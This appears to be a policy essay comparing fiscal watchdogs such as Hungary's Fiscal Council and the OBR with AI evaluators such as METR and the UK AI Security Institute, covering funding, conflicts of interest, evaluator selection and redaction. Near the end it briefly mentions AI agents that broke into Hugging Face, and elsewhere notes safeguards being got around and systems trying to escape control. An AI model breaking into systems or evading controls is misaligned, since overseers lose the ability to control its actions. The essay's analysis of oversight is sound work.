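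Hungary's Fiscal Council complained on 8 November 2010 that the draft budget did not adequately explain how the government had derived its main figures, according to MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010). It also found that planned spending on public wages did not match the government's economic assumptions. These criticisms were mild, and the council still expected the deficit to fall. In December, parliament withdrew all the council's funding and dismissed its members less than two years into their terms, according to The Orange Files' *The Budget Council*. Three unpaid members replaced them, including the central bank governor and the head of the audit office. Kopits, who had chaired the original council, reports that the government had earlier denied it some official information and threatened to cut its budget sharply.

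The new council had more formal power than the old one. Under the constitution that took effect in 2012, parliament needs the council's consent to pass a budget, a power that few fiscal institutions have. But this consent is tied to the limit on public debt, and the council had only three staff in 2021. That is too few to make a detailed forecast of its own, so the council has little basis for challenging the ministry's.

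Sixteen years after the dismissals, Hungary's official deficit figure turned out to be far too low. In September 2026, a few months after Viktor Orbán's government lost power, Euractiv's *Un « budget de la réalité » pour remettre la Hongrie sur les rails* (2026) reported that the old government had targeted a 2026 deficit of 3.7% of GDP. An audit by the new government put the inherited deficit at 8.3%. Péter Magyar, the new prime minister, claimed that Orbán's own officials had privately expected 6.8%, according to Portal Analitika's *Mađar* (2026).

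If the audit is right, the official target was too optimistic by 4.6% of GDP, about nine times the average one-year bias that Frankel and Schreger measured in European countries. But new governments benefit from finding a large deficit, because they can blame their predecessors and then take credit for reducing it. Magyar's government set its own target at 7.5%. Even the 6.8% that he attributed to Orbán's officials would be 3.1 points above the original target.

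The loss of the old council cannot explain all of this. Kopits describes optimistic projections as endemic in Hungary before the council existed, and many other things changed between 2010 and 2026. But Hungary did lose the body best placed to publish a rival figure.

A government with a large enough majority can abolish any watchdog, as Hugo Chávez did in 2000 with Venezuela's congressional budget office, three years after it opened. Kopits thinks that public opinion and the financial markets, alerted by a well-informed press, are the main protection for these institutions in such disputes. In Hungary, that pressure was too weak to change the government's mind.

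A forecaster can also stay independent with weak legal separation from government. The CPB, which is widely respected, is formally part of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. It is protected by published instructions that forbid ministers to interfere with the content of its research, and by almost 80 years of parties of every kind relying on its figures. A new body inside a ministry could copy the instructions immediately but would need decades to build a similar record.

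### How the OECD scores independence

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, turns many of these protections into a score between 0 and 1. The method appears in a paper by the OECD (2024). Each institution gets a mark for each of 23 questions, and the score is the weighted sum

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₂₃s₂₃

where s is the mark for a question, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. The weights add up to 1, in four equal groups.

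| Group | Questions | Weight of each | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 10 | 0.025 | Open competition, fixed terms, clear grounds for dismissal |
| Operations | 5 | 0.05 | Basis in law, control over hiring and pay |
| Resources | 5 | 0.05 | Separate budget line, funding for several years |
| Access to information | 3 | 0.083 | Legal right to information, a way to enforce it |

Some questions allow partial credit. For example, an institution scores 1 if the law requires it to choose its leaders on merit, and 0.5 if it does so only in practice.

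The OBR scores 0.77, compared with an average of 0.60. Its funding explains most of the 0.23 by which it falls short of a full score of 1. It has no budget line separate from the Treasury's, parliament does not vote directly on its money, and its funding is not protected from ordinary budget bargaining. If the OECD gave zero for each of these three points, together they account for 0.15 of the shortfall.

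This score is easily confused with the OECD's larger Fiscal Advocacy Index, which runs from 0 to 4 and averages 1.8. Independence makes up only a quarter of that index, and half measures how well an institution communicates and how much attention it receives. Canada's budget officer is among the leaders on the index but is not necessarily among the most independent.

The independence score is a reasonable checklist for someone writing a law, but a poor guide to whether a government will retaliate. Dismissing a head in breach of the stated criteria lowers the score by only 0.025, and failing to maintain the budget lowers it by 0.05. Hungary's council could have lost its money and its members while keeping most of its marks for the wording of its law. Staff numbers count towards a different part of the larger index, not towards independence, and institutions with 16 analysts and with 60 get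 the same mark.

Caldera Sánchez and colleagues used an earlier version of the score to examine "pinch points", the stages at which politicians can most easily put pressure on an institution. Average scores were highest for the founding law and fell at later stages, when institutions have to defend themselves in practice. The four institutions that write official forecasts, the OBR, CPB, FPB and Scottish Fiscal Commission, had the highest average independence. Governments may give official forecasters more protection because so much depends on their figures, or they may trust only well-protected bodies with the job.

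### The British and American AI institutes

Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests advanced AI models. Both began as safety institutes in November 2023 and are part of a government department.

| | OBR | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Separate body under a 2011 act | Part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
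| Who appoints the head | The Treasury, with MPs' consent | The department | The commerce secretary |
| Who can remove the head | The Treasury, with MPs' consent | The department | The commerce secretary |
| Money | £6.4 million a year | About £66 million a year (2025) | Up to $10 million (2024) |

The British institute had about ten times the OBR's budget in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. The American one is far smaller. The British director's position is a bigger weakness than the institute's funding, because the director is a civil servant whom the department can move without asking parliament.

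Ministers have already changed the name and remit of both bodies. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, dropped the word "safety" from the American institute's name and told it to concentrate on national security risks and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. In September the American institute published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That finding may well be correct, but a minister who controls what a testing body examines can get many welcome findings without changing any results.

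Neither government needed a new law for these changes. By contrast, British ministers had to amend the OBR's act just to change how often it judges the fiscal rules. The US institute got its early role from an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025, and bills in 2024 to establish it in law did not pass. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, promised legislation in November 2024 to make the British institute an independent body, but it is still part of the technology department.

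Both parent departments also promote the industry whose products the institutes test. On the day the British department renamed its institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. A finance ministry that forecasts its own deficit has a similar conflict of interest. There is no public evidence that ministers have changed a test result, and the British institute has published findings unfavourable to developers, reporting in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

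Under the OECD's method, the British institute would get no marks for a basis in law, a role for parliament in choosing its head, a separate budget line, a direct vote on its money, a budget protected from ministers or a legal right to information. These are worth 0.31 in total, so it could score at most 0.69, with full marks for everything else, such as a fixed term and clear grounds for dismissal. Its real score would probably be much lower.

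The Treasury Committee remarked in passing that Osborne's argument for a veto might also apply to other independent bodies whose chairs the government appoints. Extending the veto to the AI Security Institute would require a change in the law. Ministers could act sooner by publishing instructions like the Dutch ones, with a promise not to interfere in the choice of models to test or in the results. They could also fix the director's term and set the institute's budget for several years. It would help to have these rules in place before the institute's estimates are used to decide whether a developer has crossed a threshold, as they may be, and someone disputes the decision.

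### Hiring from the companies under review

Fiscal forecasters find it hard to compete for staff. The OBR's non-executive members note that it recruits economists from a small pool and cannot match private salaries. Average pay there was £60,372 in 2025–26, and 15.9% of the staff left during the year.

AI testers are scarcer and more expensive. The British institute has advertised research posts at up to £145,000, about what a full-time member of the OBR's committee earns (£147,356). Developers often offer more than twice that, plus shares that may be worth more than the salary. The institute would struggle to hire if it had to follow civil service pay scales strictly, so control over pay, one of the OECD's questions, matters more for an AI body than for a fiscal one.

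Many of the people who know how to test advanced models learned at the companies that build them. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI, as had Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. This experience helps because someone who has trained a model knows where its weaknesses are likely to be and which of a developer's explanations to doubt.

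Former employees may still own shares in the company they are judging, or hope to return to it. Others may have left after a quarrel and may judge it too harshly. Selling shares removes the interest that is easiest to measure. Ian Hogarth, the investor who became chair of the British institute's predecessor in 2023, agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build the most general AI models.

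Hopes of a future job are harder to deal with. Britain can make senior civil servants wait up to two years before taking certain jobs outside government, but that also puts off applicants, because two years is a long time in AI. Keeping staff from testing their former employer's models is easier, provided the team is large enough. If a team of 12 has three people from each of three developers, nine can still test any one developer's model. But if the team's only two specialists in biological weapons came from the same developer, no specialist is left to test whether that developer's model could be misused to make them.

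The OBR draws on economists in universities, the Bank of England and the civil service, few of whom hope to work for the finance minister's party. An AI institute could widen its pool of candidates by training people and paying them enough to stay. MPs could also adapt the questions they asked Haskel when they interview the head of an AI institute, and ask about shares, past employers and job offers as well as party membership.

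## Who chooses and pays private evaluators

Private organisations do most of the outside checking of AI developers, and the developer usually chooses which ones. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a developer usually either opts in to an outside evaluation or commissions and pays for one. In both cases the developer controls the terms.

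### How the choice bends an honest report

Suppose five honest evaluators estimate how much AI has sped up a developer's research. Their estimates will differ because they choose different baselines and tasks. If the estimates are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.4, the lowest of the five will be about 0.47 too low on average (1.16 standard deviations). When the true figure is 2.1, the developer can get a report of about 1.6 by hiring the evaluator whose methods give the lowest numbers. Past reports show which evaluators tend to give low estimates, so the developer doesn't need to see the result in advance.

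Repeat business makes this worse because developers invite lenient evaluators back. Those evaluators gain experience and staff, while strict ones lose access to the models. After a few years most of the experienced evaluators are lenient, even though none has lowered its standards.

Payment also gives an evaluator a reason to settle doubtful points in the client's favour, perhaps without noticing. Max Bazerman and colleagues have argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A low fee also pays for fewer tests, so the evaluator finds fewer problems.

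Credit ratings provide some evidence. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### The Gujarat trial

The best experiment on a remedy comes from pollution control. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. The plants hired the auditors and reported paying them about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

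The trial covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
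4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Engineers also re-measured some of the other plants, where the ordinary system still applied. Auditors there reported that 93% of plants met the limit on particulates, the soot and dust from their boilers. The engineers found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

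The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where the engineers found only 14%. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one.

Plants in the reformed group responded by polluting less, and six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The dirtiest plants, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties, made most of the cuts. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the 0.21 estimate, and capping the most extreme 0.5% of readings lowers it to 0.14.

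The trial introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A central pool would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, as would random assignment if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements.

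### What the trial leaves unproved for AI

The biggest difference between auditing pollution and projecting AI risk is that pollution can be measured again. A second engineer could sample the same chimney with the same equipment, and that reading was treated as the true value. A second AI evaluator can rerun a test on the same version of a model, so repeat checks could work for capability scores. But no instrument measures the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, and two evaluators who both did good work can disagree about it. Paying them to agree would reward each for guessing what the other will write. Accuracy pay, the part of the reform with the best separate evidence, is therefore the hardest part to copy for risk projections.

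The Gujarat trial also dealt with a cruder problem, because many auditors there invented readings. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. Random assignment would still remove the selection effect, since an evaluator picked at random from the five in the example would be right on average. It would not correct a mistaken belief that all five shared.

Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of plants. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and few organisations can test their models. Any draw would have to be among evaluators with the right expertise, because a simple lottery could assign a specialist in biological weapons to review a company's defences against hackers. With so few developers and evaluators, the same evaluator would soon be assigned to the same developer again.

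Finally, Gujarat's regulator had real power over the plants, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them. Even so, around 30% of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year. An AI developer that invites its evaluators can stop inviting them. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

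### Who chooses and pays today

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses free access to their models and "significant free tokens" (the units in which companies sell model use). Its funding comes mainly from donations, with a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It now refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. In an earlier forum post, its founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, listed free model access and openness to some employees' donations as conflicting incentives. Those donations could not come from senior decision-makers or make up half of METR's funding.

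METR doesn't charge developers a fee, but they still choose whether to give it access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has there. That is a fair description, but METR has still published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports. An evaluator with other funding can survive losing a developer's invitation, although it would lose its internal access to the models.

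Other nonprofit evaluators set different limits on funding. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to accept money from developers and their employees if it discloses the proportion. In 2025, unconditional donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. These percentages count only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so they would exclude a donation from someone who had left with valuable shares. Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026.

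Developers pay the commercial evaluators that test their models. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic, testing its models and safeguards. Each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but neither was available yet. Anthropic also supplies Accenture. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that no customer uses Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, on a larger scale than Accenture.

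New laws and pledges increase demand for auditors but still let developers choose them. From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to have their assessments of catastrophic risk independently audited every year. The duty falls on the developer, so the developer has to find a qualified auditor. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic signed the accord and chose its own evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists them as METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

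California's SB 813, also passed in September, has the state decide which evaluators are qualified but does not require developers to use one. Connecticut comes closer to taking the choice of evaluator away from developers, with a pilot in which the state selects up to five organisations to assess AI systems.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The plant | The plant |
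| Gujarat, trial | A random draw | A central pool |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture investing too |
| White House accord | Each company | The company or the evaluator's donors |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one, from a list the state approves | The developer |

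### Rules on conflicts of interest

In its October update, Anthropic also says that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets the financial condition. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be well under 1% of the firm's revenue. The condition is harder to meet for Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, because the people who write the reports may depend on the contract even if the parent company doesn't.

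The evaluators' own association wants stricter rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership. It calls for evaluators that developers neither own nor govern, that have no "other significant commercial business" with those developers, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. Accenture uses Claude Code, so it is hard to see how the partnership could satisfy the rule on other business.

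The forum also has a detailed standard, AEF-1, with a checklist for evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found several gaps in it. The checklist includes a question about whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but none about whether they recently left or have a job offer. One member of METR's team for its November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR could still correctly answer "no". METR disclosed the talks separately, but this did not remove the incentive to favor a potential employer.

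Scientific journals usually consider interests over a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, treats those from the previous 48 months as relevant. A period that long would be awkward for AI, since METR became a separate organisation only in December 2023. An evaluator could more easily bar its staff from discussing jobs with a company while they are reviewing it and for some months afterwards.

AEF-1 also forbids the company under review from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a rival from doing so. OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and the standard would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still held. A rival's stake would bias the evaluator toward harshness, the opposite of the bias from a client's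 fee, because the rival gains from a harsh review.

No disclosure form can deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That requires someone other than the developer to issue the invitations.

### Making companies pay without choosing

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. To keep auditors independent, they recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want an accreditation scheme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, with government-approved standards.

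In Gujarat, these measures were not enough on their own. Auditors there already had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance, because the plant still chose and paid them and hardly anyone checked their work. American company auditing also has an overseer, created by a 2002 law after a series of accounting scandals, but companies still pay their auditors. An "auditor of auditors" for AI would need to repeat a random share of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

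Brundage and colleagues say that other ways of paying auditors should be "urgently explored". Several of them work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if audits became normal.

Kalkar and colleagues focus on funding and propose collecting money into a fund and distributing it to evaluators approved by an oversight body. This is meant to separate those who pay from those who evaluate without burdening taxpayers. The oversight body could be part of a regulator or stand alone. They also emphasize everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so evaluators would have to cover much more than the catastrophic risks that most current laws address.

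Getting developers to give up control is likely to be harder than raising the money. If five developers each paid into a pool what Anthropic expects to invest in the Accenture partnership, the pool would receive $1 billion a year, more than ten times the British AI Security Institute's budget in 2025. Contributions would have to be compulsory, because a company could otherwise threaten to stop paying. A fixed formula, such as a share of revenue, would avoid the kind of budget negotiation that the OBR has with the Treasury.

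Someone would still have to match evaluators with developers. The fund could do this by drawing lots among the evaluators qualified to assess a particular risk, and it could let developers object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a security problem. It would also need a protected board, because developers and ministers who could no longer choose evaluators would have good reason to try to choose the people running the fund.

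California approves evaluators but does not require developers to use them, while Illinois requires developers to undergo audits but lets them pick the auditor. A state that approved evaluators, required audits, and added the lottery and the pool would be close to the Gujarat design.

### Donors and staff with views of their own

Evaluators that take no money from developers still need other funders. In his earlier *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations are closely tied to the industry. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good and has spent heavily on preventing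 an AI catastrophe. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that inspected oil companies.

These ties could distort a report in either direction. An evaluator with friends at a developer, or donors who own its shares, may be too lenient. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Donors who think AI could destroy humanity may prefer to fund evaluators who agree with them, and those evaluators may interpret ambiguous results as signs of danger. The two pressures may not cancel out, and they could easily affect different parts of the same report.

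One reply is that METR's published judgements fit neither accusation well. METR has agreed with Anthropic's low risk ratings, which a group determined to raise the alarm would be unlikely to do, and in the same reviews it found Anthropic's arguments inadequate. This evidence is useful, but critics and defenders can both cite it selectively, because only METR's agreement with the ratings favours the company.

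METR also has varied donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and funds linked to effective altruism, so losing one might not ruin it. However, its list of supporters doesn't show how much each gave, and one donor could still provide most of its money. METR could address this by publishing each donor's share of its funding, as Transluce does for the share from developers' employees.

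Bak-Coleman expects evaluators to reply that former employees have sold their shares or changed their views. He answers that public trust depends on how evaluation is structured as well as on individual honesty. He is right about trust, but his objection would apply to almost anyone able to do the work, because few people learn to test advanced models without working for a developer or for an organisation that such donors support. Other evaluators are also open to pressure, since commercial firms want the developer's business and public institutes answer to ministers.

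Kalkar and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Lawmakers would set the criteria for which AI systems need checking, and evaluators would apply those criteria without deciding which risks deserve regulation. An evaluator with strong views on extinction could still misjudge a test result, but could not make extinction the only subject of the audit.

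## Access to information and the right to publish

A forecaster with safe funding and independent staff can still fail if the body it checks withholds data, avoids asking for a forecast, or cuts unwelcome findings before publication. British governments have withheld data from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) and avoided asking it for forecasts. AI developers can usually do all three to an evaluator without breaking any law.

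### The OBR's right to information

In 2011, Parliament put the OBR into law and gave it a "right of access (at any reasonable time) to all Government information" that it reasonably needs for its work. The Treasury Committee points out that the OBR can also require anyone who holds the information to explain it. This power matters because officials adjust raw figures in ways that an outsider cannot see from a spreadsheet.

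A forecaster can use a right to information only if it knows the information exists. Before the March 2024 budget, the UK Treasury knew of about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' spending limits for 2024–25 and did not tell the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR learned of it only after the July election, when the new chancellor published a list of expected overspending. In October 2024, the OBR concluded that the missing information would have led it to a materially different spending forecast. The Treasury accepted the OBR's recommendations for sharing more information.

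The OBR also depends on departments' analysts to produce much of its forecast. Curtice and colleagues describe constant contact between Treasury and OBR teams before each budget, and think this level of "entanglement" may be unsustainable. A department can influence the result without hiding anything, because an analyst who models a tax makes dozens of small assumptions and the OBR has time to question only some of them. The OBR decides every final figure, but it often starts from one that someone else supplied. Curtice and colleagues want it to have enough money to do more of the analysis itself.

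### A budget without a forecast

Kwasi Kwarteng became chancellor on 6 September 2022. The OBR sent him a draft forecast that day and offered to update it to include his policies, but he did not ask for the update. On 23 September he announced his "mini-budget", with tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, on top of an expensive scheme to hold down energy bills. The announcement came with no official forecast, though two days earlier the Institute for Fiscal Studies had estimated borrowing under the measures it expected.

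Three days later the pound fell to a record low against the dollar. Within a week the interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from below 4% to about 5%. Pension funds that had borrowed against their bonds had to sell them to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying bonds to stop the fall. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the tax cuts three days later, and Liz Truss, the prime minister, announced her resignation on 20 October. Hunt's budget statement in November came with an OBR forecast.

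Curtice and colleagues think the episode is strong evidence that independent forecasters are valuable. It is a single case, and other things contributed to the crisis. Interest rates were rising around the world, the pension funds were unusually exposed, and investors might have disliked the tax cuts just as much with a forecast. But investors knew that the OBR could have produced a forecast, so its absence suggested that the government expected a bad one. A forecast might also have changed the policy, since ministers would have known that everyone would see the borrowing figures on the day.

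Under the fiscal lock of 2024, the OBR can publish a forecast without waiting for a request if a government announces lasting tax or spending changes worth at least 1% of GDP. The 2022 tax cuts were worth about 1.8% of the £2.5 trillion GDP, so they would have triggered the lock.

### Fixed dates and an early release

In Britain the chancellor chooses the date of the budget, and the OBR publishes its forecast once the chancellor finishes speaking. The Dutch have a fixed calendar, which Curtice and colleagues describe. The CPB publishes a forecast every spring, and ministers use its figures to prepare the budget over the summer. In August it publishes a draft forecast for the budget, for ministers to consider in their final decisions. On budget day, the third Tuesday of September, it publishes a note on whatever the budget has changed. A Dutch minister therefore cannot postpone bad figures,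 and anyone can compare the figures from before and after the government's decisions.

The British system depends on keeping the forecast secret until the chancellor's Budget speech, but in November 2025 the forecast got out early. The OBR had uploaded the file in advance to a web address that followed the pattern of earlier ones. Outsiders guessed the address and read the forecast, including the government's tax measures, before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, began speaking. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned five days later.

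After an investigation by the National Cyber Security Centre, the Treasury began publishing the OBR's market-sensitive documents on GOV.UK, which is designed to handle documents under embargo. This makes another leak less likely, but it also means that the Treasury now runs the page carrying the OBR's assessments of its plans. The risk of interference is small, because a delay to a forecast on budget day would almost certainly be noticed. The OBR could reduce it further by keeping the right to publish on its own site if the GOV.UK copy is late.

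Curtice and colleagues propose a larger change: publishing the "pre-measures" forecast before the budget. This forecast shows what would happen to the economy and the public finances if the government changed nothing. At present the OBR sends it to the Treasury in several rounds and only the government sees it, which makes selective briefing easy. On 4 November 2025 Reeves prepared voters for tax rises, citing weaker productivity. After the budget, the OBR disclosed that it had told the Treasury on 31 October that she was on course to meet her main fiscal rule with £4.2 billion to spare, because higher tax receipts had made up for the weaker productivity. Reeves replied that such a thin margin still justified tax rises. She may have been right, but voters could not judge this at the time because they had heard about the weaker productivity and not the higher tax receipts.

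Curtice and colleagues acknowledge a good reason for secrecy, since it lets the government have its response ready when the forecast comes out. Early publication would give households and investors weeks to worry about what ministers might do, though they were already worrying in 2025, with worse information. The Treasury instead chose less disclosure, announcing that the OBR would not publish its full forecast timetable before the spring 2026 statement, because the dates had fed speculation.

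### METR's changing terms

An AI evaluator has no legal right of access like the OBR's. Its access depends on an agreement with the developer, which also determines who controls the text. METR worked under at least three sets of terms in 2026.

| METR's work | What METR saw | What the company controlled | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on AI agents inside four developers, February–March | The best internal models, their raw reasoning and company data | Its own non-public information, and whether to leave unannounced | Only those it judged highly relevant |
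| Review of Anthropic's misalignment rating, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Every part of the text, and whether METR could publish it at all | That Anthropic had made none |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, 5 November | Scores of unreleased models, training metrics and interviews with staff | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had made many, and where they mattered |

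The pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies could not approve or reject the public report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But any participant could have left silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. By contrast, people could see that the mini-budget had no forecast.

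METR was unusually frank about the pressure it felt. It depends on good relations with the companies and said that this affected how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, though readers choosing between them, or legislators worried about the worst of them, would most want such comparisons. METR stood by its conclusions. A redaction clause would not reveal this kind of restraint, because the evaluator itself leaves the material out.

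Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review of its misalignment rating. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but not in their conclusions. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic offered METR wider access, and expected different terms in future. An evaluator who knows about a veto may write more gently even if it is never used, though the published review was harsh about Anthropic's evidence.

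METR has also published what it wrote before a developer responded. In May, METR (2026) released its original review of Anthropic's February report, an updated review, and an appendix on the differences, and recommended the original. Anthropic had shown METR non-public material for that review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions a version with five passages that Anthropic removed from the public one.

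On 14 October METR published principles for its risk assessments. Under these principles, as applied in November, METR could tell readers whether the developer had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. On 15 October Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which lets the team look through internal systems instead of waiting for the company to send documents. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes.

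A developer can widen one kind of access while leaving another closed. In the spring pilot, METR tested the companies' best internal models. For the November assessment, it received much more internal data, but Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more than it had expected.

### What Anthropic removed in November

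METR could publish its main conclusions freely, including the estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The data METR saw included metrics from each stage of training, the computing power used in each, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz reports that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop the acceleration. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some items hard to describe without revealing them.

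Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers, and METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

Redaction can bias a report even when every remaining sentence is true. Suppose an evaluator has ten indicators of how much a company's progress has sped up. The true speedup is a factor of 2, and the indicators scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the company removes the five highest, the other five will average about 1.7. A reader who sees only those will conclude that the company is well below a threshold of 2.

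If an evaluator can also publish its own estimate and say that it rests on hidden evidence, readers can notice the problem. They can compare the estimate of 2 with the visible average of 1.7 and infer that the missing indicators were higher. No one has shown that Anthropic removed evidence in this way, and METR's overall judgement of about 2 was close to the 1.9 it calculated from the benchmark data it could publish. The example shows that the right to state a conclusion and the right to disclose redactions work much better together.

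### Verdicts and evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that outside investigators should work like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can instead of just their verdicts. Readers would then have to trust the investigators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgement. Cotra thinks conventional audits do not yet suit AI because auditors check precise claims by settled methods. In Cotra's view, developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape control.

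Cotra expects this to help in three ways. Developers would learn how their rivals handle safety problems in enough detail to try the same methods, which legal and social barriers rarely let them discuss in private. Scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain little from faster progress, could help set safety standards. And outsiders could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which is difficult if each publishes only a sentence saying the risk is low.

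Outsiders have already produced useful criticism of METR's time horizons because METR publishes the data behind them. They reworked the estimates and showed how much the results depend on uncertain figures for how long tasks take humans. Nobody can do the same for most of the November assessment. METR also limits the most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename, so even colleagues may be unable to check each other's reasoning (METR, 2026).

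Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible. Her team's report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

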